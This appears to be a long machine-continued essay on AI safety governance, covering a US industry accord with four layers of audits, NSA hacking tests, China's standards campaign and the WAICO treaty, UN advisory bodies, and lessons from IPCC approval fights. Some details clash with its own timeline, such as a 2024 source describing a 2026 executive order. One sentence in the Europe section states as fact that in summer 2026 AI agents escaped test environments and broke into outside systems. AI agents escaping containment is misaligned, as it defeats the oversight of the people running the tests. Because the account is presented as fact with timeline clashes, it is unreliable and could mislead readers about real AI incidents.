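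The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NASA began revising its public pages, including its beginner's guide, now called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in three years.

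Each signatory of the Accord promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost word for word:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
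2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

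The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said the companies should police themselves and called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

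The four layers closely resemble how large companies check their accounts. Managers run controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm gives an opinion and a committee of the board reads the reports. In finance, however, American law specifies much of how these checks work. Since 2002 the auditors of listed companies have had to register with an oversight board that inspects their work, and the law forbids them to sell many other services to the companies they audit. Auditors also judge the accounts against published accounting rules.

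The Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai would profit from a rule that limited this work to qualified firms, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading two pages. Under the Accord, to use Desai's example, a firm could help design a company's safety controls, then audit them and report favourably. A company could also limit the audit to its minor risks, and customers might mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

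The missing criteria deserve even more attention than the missing qualifications. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose one developer's procedure for the network break-in test requires 50 attempts and another's requires 3,000. If every attempt fails, the first developer's result is much weaker evidence, but both auditors could truthfully report that the controls worked as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

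For now the companies fill these gaps through regular meetings and internal standards. Audit firms will fill some of them too. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established security examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could also give their auditors the risk definitions they have to write under the EU's Code of Practice. Meta did not sign the code, so it would have to start from something else.

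### The task force and the centre

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company audits. That experience may help with the Accord but is less useful for judging whether a hacking test works. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which had a formal role under the June order, was missing from the new project.

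A month later, the ABC News report said that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press had this from two former officials who would not be named, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the claim is less well supported than the facts about the centre's budget and vacant post. On paper, CAISSI is still part of the Commerce Department.

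Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do little for outsiders if the centre still published nothing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

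### The December deadlines

The Accord set no deadlines. On 3 December, after the task force met the companies, the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The list names SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Musk had signed.

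The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. A careful auditor would hesitate to agree a price and scope before the standards are finished, or would help to write them. Helping to write them would create the conflict of interest Desai warned about. The dates remain voluntary, and there is none for completing an audit. Still, the public can check whether each company has an auditor on 1 January.

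### The case for secrecy and the case against

The administration has a good argument about speed. NIST took about 18 months to write its risk framework, and JTC 21 has had one standard cited in more than five years of work. The June order gave officials 60 days, and they had a framework to show companies around the deadline. AI models improved a great deal while the slower bodies worked.

Its argument about security is also strong. A test that includes working attacks would help attackers if it leaked, and a model trained on the questions would get a misleading score. Companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if the government promises to protect their trade secrets, as the order does. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the order. OpenAI added a mild reservation, saying that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions, informed by technical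 expertise and broad stakeholder input".

The government makes the bolder claim on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". That happened with TCP/IP, but it is much less likely to happen with safety tests. A hospital in Brazil that buys an American model does not adopt the NSA's threshold by doing so, and could not adopt it even if it wanted to.

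The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, gives the fullest criticism of the June order. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. In their 2024 joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes found such mistakes only by comparing their work, so a single agency working in secret might never notice its own.

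Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark. These already have security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", because a bank that is refused early access currently can't tell why.

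Officials could answer much of the criticism without revealing any attacks by publishing the test procedure and keeping the test material secret. For example, the NSA could say that it makes 300 attempts on each network with the model's safeguards switched off, and that one success in 100 is too many, without describing the networks. Statisticians could then object to the numbers, and a small developer could build a similar test. Attackers could learn from the published threshold roughly how capable a covered model is, but they can already learn that from the companies' announcements.

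### What NIST still does in public

NIST already works in roughly this way on less sensitive subjects. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST has long tested face recognition software on photographs that developers have never seen and so cannot prepare for, and it publishes the results by company. In 2019 these tests showed that many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and companies could not dismiss the finding as a rival's propaganda.

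NIST also maintains its AI Risk Management Framework and is planning a version for critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) still lists testing, guidelines and standards among its aims. American AI testing has thus split into public work by NIST on how well models perform and how organisations should manage them, and government work that outsiders can't follow on whether a particular model is too dangerous.

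### Which powers moved

| Power | NIST and its institute, 2023–24 | Hacking tests under the June order | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone could comment on the framework; two companies agreed to model tests | Security agencies and developers that volunteer | Six companies and the auditors they hire |
| Who sets the agenda | Congress and the White House in outline, NIST in detail | The White House, which chose hacking | The White House and the companies |
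| Who settles disputes | NIST | The director of the NSA | Each company's board |
| Whether the result binds | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The first three powers moved, but not all of them went to the White House. The NSA took over deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking, and companies kept or gained most of the other decisions. One group of government experts replaced another in running the hacking tests, so the loss was mainly of outside scrutiny rather than skill. Diplomats had no part in the move.

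Nobody in Washington had used the power to make a standard binding, so that power did not move. Congress could use it by writing the Accord's four layers into law, as the signatories suggested it might. By then the companies and their auditors will have spent months or years deciding what "independent" and "as intended" mean in practice, and legislators in a hurry may adopt their answers.

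## China, the United Nations and standards as diplomacy

Diplomats are central to China's approach, though they had no part in moving American AI testing to the White House. The Chinese government plans standards as industrial policy and promotes them abroad as foreign policy. Since 2023 it has made several proposals for governing AI worldwide, and one of them became a treaty in July 2026.

### Who writes China's standards

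China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) draws up the list of national standards to be written and assigns each project to a technical committee. The committee's members, who come from companies, universities and research institutes, write the draft. The Standardization Administration of China, which has been part of SAMR since 2018, issues the finished standard and represents the country in ISO. SAMR therefore starts, supervises and approves the work, whereas the European Commission chooses the subjects of harmonised standards but has to ask private associations to write them and wait for the result.

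For a long time China mostly adopted standards that other countries had written. Officials now say they want China to move from following international rules to making them. A 2021 national plan set targets for 2025 that included writing national standards in less than 18 months on average and turning more than 85 percent of relevant international standards into Chinese ones, so the government still intended to adopt international rules as well as make them. In 2024 four government bodies set a target for China to have at least 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and to have taken part in at least 20 international ones.

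China's most precise AI requirements come from its national cybersecurity standards committee. Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe the committee's standard for generative AI, TC260-003, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026). Before training a model on a data source, a developer must sample 4,000 items from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information.

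This is a good statistical test. A source in which 6 percent of items break the rule would pass less than once in a hundred attempts, and two laboratories that agreed on the category would nearly always reach the same verdict. But the category includes political speech that the Communist Party forbids, as well as material that most countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism. Engineers on the committee can debate whether 4,000 items are enough, but not whether criticism of the party should be allowed.

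### The count of 78

On 24 November 2026, SAMR official Sun Wei told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua reprinted in Global Times, SAMR led 29 of them with companies and research institutes. These cover general matters such as data governance, human-computer interaction, and security and trustworthiness. SAMR coordinated 15 technical bodies that worked on the other 49, which cover the use of AI in sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

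The figure shows that the government can organise many companies and committees around one goal, as well as what their priorities are. Nearly two-thirds of the standards concern applications, where Chinese manufacturers have products to sell. Security is only one subject among the rest, and Sun did not mention any test for dangerous abilities, such as the network break-in test.

Sun did not name the 78 standards or the bodies responsible for them, or say how many were finished. The body matters because a standard from ISO's AI subcommittee, SC 42, needs a two-thirds vote of the participating national bodies, while the ITU may approve a text that industry then ignores. Nor did Sun say how many companies or countries use any of the standards, so the count does not distinguish widely used standards from unused ones. The 2024 target was to take part in only 20 international standards, not to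 lead them, so the agency is probably counting over a longer period or using a generous definition of an AI standard.

The agency also announced a guideline on the risks of generative AI, written with several other countries. It covers deepfakes and "poisoning" (planting bad data so that a model misbehaves). SAMR called it the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. A proposal still has to go through drafting and pass a ballot, and China's Wi-Fi encryption scheme lost its ballot in 2006.

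Wong and Fedasiuk report an official figure of 505 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, on all subjects, and say that Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards that year. They acknowledge the debate over whether such numbers reflect real ability or an effort to maximise volume. A better measure would be the share of Chinese proposals that other countries approve and then use, but the Chinese government does not publish that figure.

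### The Action Plan and the new organisation

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points cover subjects including computing infrastructure, data, energy use and training for developing countries. It supports standards work through ISO, IEC and the ITU. On safety, it favours risk assessments and sharing information about threats, but it contains no test, threshold or deadline. It remains a statement of Chinese policy that no other government had to sign.

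Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at the same conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes it as a body for shaping global standards, and reports that Li warned delegates about an AI "monopoly". Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country.

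Officials were still setting up the organisation in November. The agreement takes effect after three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries were founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, in Chinese for Xinhua). The agreement still needed two more ratifications.

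Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, published an article-by-article commentary on the WAICO agreement in August 2026. WAICO's functions include aligning its members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its only permanent organs are a council of member states and a secretariat. The council may add working groups, but the agreement does not give engineers or companies a role in decisions. Companies may contribute money if the council approves.

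The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries ratify, a quorum will be 26 members, and 18 votes will pass a decision if only 26 members vote. A state that wants to block a technical rule needs enough allies to vote with it, but doesn't have to give a technical reason. ISO doesn't count votes against a draft unless they come with reasons.

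WAICO's standards might also have legal force under trade law, which treats a body as international if it is open to all WTO members. The WAICO agreement opens membership to every state, but the council has to approve each application. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to recognise a tuna-fishing agreement as an international standards body, partly because new members could join only if existing members agreed by consensus to invite them. WAICO's standing would probably depend on whether its council approves applications as a formality and whether the organisation does any serious standards work.

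WAICO may not do much standards work soon. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the office that follows Chinese standards for Europe's standards bodies, lists three priorities: training and research, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations. These are more like the work of a development and trade agency than that of a standards body. Although WAICO plans to support the UN, it is independent of it, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

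### From Paris to New Delhi

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park had moved away from safety by the time France hosted one in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The statement contained nothing that a laboratory could test, and governments did not produce the shared risk thresholds they had promised in Seoul.

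India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and the United Kingdom joined China in endorsing the declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The head of the American delegation told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, but he could endorse the text because it was voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. The closest thing to a technical result was a promise by several companies to improve tests of their models in more languages. They did not agree on which tests to use or what score would be good enough.

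The refusal in Paris and the agreement in New Delhi therefore made little difference to AI safety standards. The New Delhi text was easier for governments to sign partly because it committed them to less.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the assembly appoints them. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

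The assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. Two of the members are nevertheless American, and two are Chinese.

The assembly appoints the panel's members but does not approve what they write. This arrangement falls between those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the *International AI Safety Report*, which also summarise research for governments.

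| Report | What governments decide | Who has the last word on the text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries for policymakers | They nominate authors and negotiate the wording | Governments, line by line |
| *International AI Safety Report* | They nominate one group of reviewers | The writers |
| UN panel's reports | They appoint the members from the secretary-general's list | The panel |

The advantage of the UN's method is that governments can't weaken a finding in exchange for something else, but the vote to appoint the panel still gives it a claim to speak to all of them. The risk is in the choice of members, because a list balanced by region and nationality may not include the best specialists on a narrow question, such as how many attempts a hacking test needs. Outspoken candidates may also expect a government to object to them. The panel's work can inform an AI safety standard, but the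 resolution does not ask the panel to write one.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its preliminary report there. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report describes human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on children's safety, a network for training, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency, none of which sets a test that a model must pass.

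The dialogue's co-chairs write a summary instead of negotiating a text with every delegation. Governments are due to look for common positions after the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, and bargaining over wording is more likely to begin then. So far governments have taken authority over who takes part and what they discuss. The UN has not tried to write AI safety standards, so governments have not displaced experts from that work.

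Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for human rights in AI policy, think the UN has become a leading force in the field. Magliveras is much more sceptical, arguing that the UN process cannot produce binding law on AI and that this failure creates an opening for organisations such as WAICO. But WAICO has not produced any binding rules either.

### Shanghai, and two less formal routes

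China signed the WAICO agreement nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, on the eve of the World AI Conference. The conference and its intergovernmental meeting drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The treaty's promise to align unspecified technical standards was the closest the meeting came to a technical requirement.

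That month in Seoul, the international network of AI institutes, which China has not joined, finished a technical guide to automated testing. The testers there also worked for governments, so the main difference was that testing was their job.

Chinese-sponsored expert groups have come closer to addressing those tests than Chinese diplomats have. The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, runs an AI safety programme with contributors from Europe and from Chinese companies and universities. Its first report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), argues for a UN-centred system. The second, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is more practical. It recommends that models be tested for dangerous abilities before release, that thresholds be set in advance, and that countries coordinate their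 evaluations so that others can compare and review the results.

Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well prepared 24 countries were, using 22 indicators. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so a country with a good law but no inspectors could do well on it. The executive summary gives no threshold for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous, but it shows that specialists in China and Europe can describe the same gaps.

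Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the programme's leaders, also chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI Act. Experts can work on both sides of a diplomatic divide more easily than governments can, at least while they are giving advice rather than writing law.

### Europe after the American midterms

European governments have wanted more than advice since the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed it. The EU backed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises reporting by POLITICO. President Trump had dismissed the idea that AI could threaten human existence as a "hoax". On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European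 resistance* (2026) reported that his own plans for cooperation were meeting resistance in Europe.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. The European Commission then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weaker president would be more willing to agree (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the *Financial Times*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw talks with Congress as a chance to raise the question of worldwide rules, but expected them to take time. Her caution was sensible because the American president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them only by a two-thirds vote, which one party rarely has. Congress could pass a domestic law on AI testing, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

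The Commission is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, and most of what they announced concerned investment. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed international cooperation on AI governance and said they would return to it in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board that Canada proposed. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on recommendations that each country then applies itself. If the new board worked the same way, it might give the officials who supervise AI companies a regular place to agree on test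 methods. The campaigners also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, which is one of the few requests in the diplomatic debate that would require somebody to repeat a measurement.

None of these proposals contains a testable requirement yet. The nearest precedent for a binding agreement is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Its obligations are general principles about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each country decides how to carry them out.

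### A threat to open standards

Wong and Fedasiuk see China's campaign as a threat to the United States and also to free expression, since it spreads political controls. They worry that other countries will copy the Chinese rules on training data and on registering algorithms. Chinese companies already comply with those rules, while an American company would have to build a separate version for each country that adopted them, censor its main model or leave the market.

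They describe three ways the rules can spread: through international standards bodies, through regional agreements, and through the sale of data centres, networks and models together with advice on how to regulate them. They think the third matters most. Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and is translating Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia.

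Wong and Fedasiuk have fairly strong evidence that Chinese models carry political content with them. DeepSeek's models won't discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989, and the bias persists when researchers remove the filters and run the models on their own computers. The evidence that this content spreads through standards bodies is much weaker. DeepSeek's models behave this way because the company trained them for the Chinese market, which did not require any foreign government to adopt TC260-003. A government that bought Chinese equipment might adopt Chinese rules for convenience, but Wong and Fedasiuk mostly show that this could happen, not how often it has.

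To threaten open standard-setting, China would also have to change how the standards bodies work. In ISO, it still needs other countries' votes. WAICO offers it a forum with fewer sceptical engineers, and WAICO's members might later vote together in ISO or the ITU. That would be a serious problem, and voting records in those bodies over the next few years could show whether it is happening.

### Ordinary industrial policy

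Other governments also use standards to help their companies. In 1987 European Community ministers made member states reserve radio frequencies for GSM, and the EU later promoted its idea of "trustworthy AI" until ISO took it up. The White House says whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards, and NIST has presented American work on test methods as a way to reflect American values. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves want Washington to take part in international bodies to protect American interests, and they compare China's rules with European ones that have delayed American products.

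SAMR's figures support this interpretation better than the alarmed one. Smart water management and logistics are subjects one would expect from a government that wants to sell industrial equipment. The United States Studies Centre also found that China's growing role in ISO and IEC mostly followed its economic growth and research.

The comparison is limited partly because American and European firms can usually oppose their governments' positions in a committee without losing their business, even though officials can press them. Lenovo's founder, by contrast, had to answer accusations of betraying China over a vote on 5G codes. TC260-003 also goes well beyond industrial policy, because it sets rules about political speech. China seems to practise ordinary industrial policy in most of its international AI standards and political control in its domestic rules for chatbots, so assessing one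 tells us little about the other.

### A say for other countries

The case for China's diplomacy is strongest among countries that had little part in earlier arrangements. A UN report in 2024 found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one (UN DESA, *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance gave the new organisation some legitimacy.

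Formal exclusion was only part of the problem. ISO's AI subcommittee had 49 participating countries by 2025 and other national bodies may join, but many governments lack engineers with the time to read drafts and the money to travel to meetings. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That would be about eight a year for each of the 118 countries in the UN's count, too few to change an economy but perhaps eventually enough to staff a small standards committee. If China chose the curriculum and the tools, those engineers might also favour Chinese standards. SESEC raises a similar possibility, leaving open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led rules.

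European specialists who discussed WAICO for CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia, were similarly divided. One thought WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. The economist Alicia García Herrero saw Xi's speech as a sign that China intends to dominate the next phase of AI. Both could be right, since a dominant supplier can also insist on rigorous testing.

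Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI institutes, so it will be able to compare the two. In the network, Kenya checked models' answers in Kiswahili, although richer members had chosen the models and the measures. Its vote in WAICO will count as much as China's, but the organisation has not yet given it any technical text to vote on.

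## What is lost when bargaining replaces expert consensus

If WAICO's council ever votes on a technical text, most of the people in the room will probably be diplomats. Governments have not yet negotiated the wording of an AI safety test, so the evidence about what might go wrong comes mainly from other fields such as climate science, human rights and weapons. A standard that diplomats negotiate may be less precise, slower to change and harder for outsiders to check than one that specialists write. Governments may also trade parts of it for concessions on unrelated issues.

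### Precision

Suppose governments are negotiating a rule for AI models that might be able to break into a well-defended network. One delegation wants developers to show that a model's success rate is below 10 percent. Another fears that this would delay its companies' products. They settle on a requirement for "appropriate testing", which both can sign because each can interpret it as it likes.

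One developer then tests its model 10 times and another tests its model 50 times, and neither model succeeds. To see how much each result proves, a tester looks for the success rate at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the chance of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

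If no attempt in a test succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 26 percent for 10 attempts and about 6 percent for 50. Only the longer test supports a claim that the model is under the 10 percent limit, but "appropriate testing" covers both. A developer needs at least 29 attempts without a success to support that claim.

The short test would also let dangerous models through fairly often. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail all 10 attempts in about one test out of nine, but will fail all 50 in only about one test out of 70,000. If the text does not require developers to report every test, the developer of such a model could repeat the short one until the model failed every attempt, which would take about nine tests on average, and report only that result.

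Neither result helps if the tester failed to draw out the model's full ability. Suppose a model's break-in attempts succeed 1 percent of the time with basic instructions and 40 percent of the time with better tools. With the basic instructions, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all 50 attempts fail, and the developer could truthfully report that its test had ruled out rates above 6 percent. It is much harder to specify how much effort testers should make than how many attempts they should run.

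Negotiators often defend vague wording as a first step, hoping that governments will make at least some effort to follow it. This is hard to test, because governments tend to use vague words for the subjects they disagree about most, and the disagreement itself may explain poor compliance. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles, which describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution. According to Good Authority, a political science website, a handful of practitioners drafted the principles in a couple of days in 1991, and governments adopted them two years later without weakening them. Whether a provision was firm or flexible therefore depended less than usual on how controversial it was.

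Linos and Pegram compared 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm provisions closely, although the principles were not binding. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible provisions or reduced their efforts on them. A developer under commercial pressure has a similar reason to do the specified tasks and neglect the rest.

Vague wording can still be useful if somebody has the job of making it precise. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy because no single figure would suit both hiring software and machine parts, and the legislators expected a standards committee to supply the detail. Experts also write vaguely when they disagree, as the AI companies did when they described dangerous help with biological weapons as "significant" or "meaningful". Diplomats do more damage when they blur a point that specialists agree on,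 for example that 10 attempts are too few to support a 10 percent limit.

### What governments changed in the climate reports

The IPCC, which assesses climate research for 195 governments, is the most closely studied case of governments altering expert writing. Volunteer scientists write each report, which can exceed 2,000 pages, and a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments accept the full report without discussing it line by line (IPCC, 2024), but they approve the summary sentence by sentence, and all must agree.

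In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes the sessions she observed. The report's authors sit on a podium while delegates comment on each sentence. If a few delegates still object, they may huddle with the authors at the back of the room, and wider disputes go to a separate "contact group". If delegates can't agree on wording, governments can record the disagreement or delete the passage. The authors have some power too, because a change without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

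Government approval usually makes the IPCC's summaries for policymakers longer. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions and found that all eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. They also classified 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's writers had made about two-thirds of these before the approval meeting, in response to written comments and mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the meeting more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy.

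The favourable findings about purpose need some caution, because the researchers judged the purpose of each revision themselves, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced this summary. Field conceded in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that some sentences became "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

Governments made the large cuts in text that bore on ongoing negotiations. They were preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference when they approved the 2014 summary on reducing emissions. They cut its section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Later that year they deleted a box about the central objective of the UN climate treaty from another summary. They had approved and lengthened a similar box in the impacts summary a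 few months earlier, so the subject alone does not explain the deletion.

Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had led the writing on cooperation, protested in a letter to the group's co-chairs. The contact group on the cooperation section started at about 11 at night and had two hours to agree on text. Stavins (2014) recounts in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that several of its members were also negotiators at the UN climate talks, and that nearly all rejected any text that seemed inconsistent with their positions there. By his estimate, the group deleted almost 75 percent of the section, sometimes because only one or two countries objected to an example.

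In the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the co-chairs replied that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings and that the authors had agreed to the shorter text. Stavins later said he had agreed only because refusing "would have brought down the house of cards". Both sides accepted that the chapters and the longer technical summary lost no substance. The missing findings were still available there, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary for policymakers.

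Governments do not always succeed in changing what the experts write. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the carbon budget, which links the world's total carbon dioxide emissions to a given amount of warming. *Changing climate change* recounts that the authors had prepared for the objections, and the finding survived. Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. But China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 summary, according to an observers' account reported by Stars and Stripes (2023).

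The summaries may also err in the other direction. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke describes a preprint in which Galiani and colleagues claim that the summaries make more extreme statements than the chapters support. The data were not yet available, and Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, calls the findings preliminary. If they hold up, government approval softens the science less than Stavins's experience suggests.

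Governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, but they can still do it. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5 degrees of warming and had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the next climate conference.

Negotiating an AI test would be more like negotiating the section on cooperation than the carbon budget, because a strict threshold could keep a country's best model off the market. The test would also lack the IPCC's safeguard unless the experts published their full recommendation beside the agreed text. Publishing both would let readers see that the experts had asked for 50 attempts and governments had settled on 10.

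### Speed of revision

A committee of engineers can usually correct a mistake in a standard without reopening the rest of it. A treaty is harder to correct because any government that likes the old bargain can resist a new one. The ITU's 1988 telecommunication rules went 24 years without a revision, and many states then rejected the new version. The British, American and Singaporean AI institutes, by contrast, found and fixed faults in their answer-checking software during a single exercise.

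The talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's direction, are an example of diplomatic delay. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to discuss the subject. They took 13 years to agree, on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules, and gave themselves two more years to draft them. They left open whether the rules would be binding.

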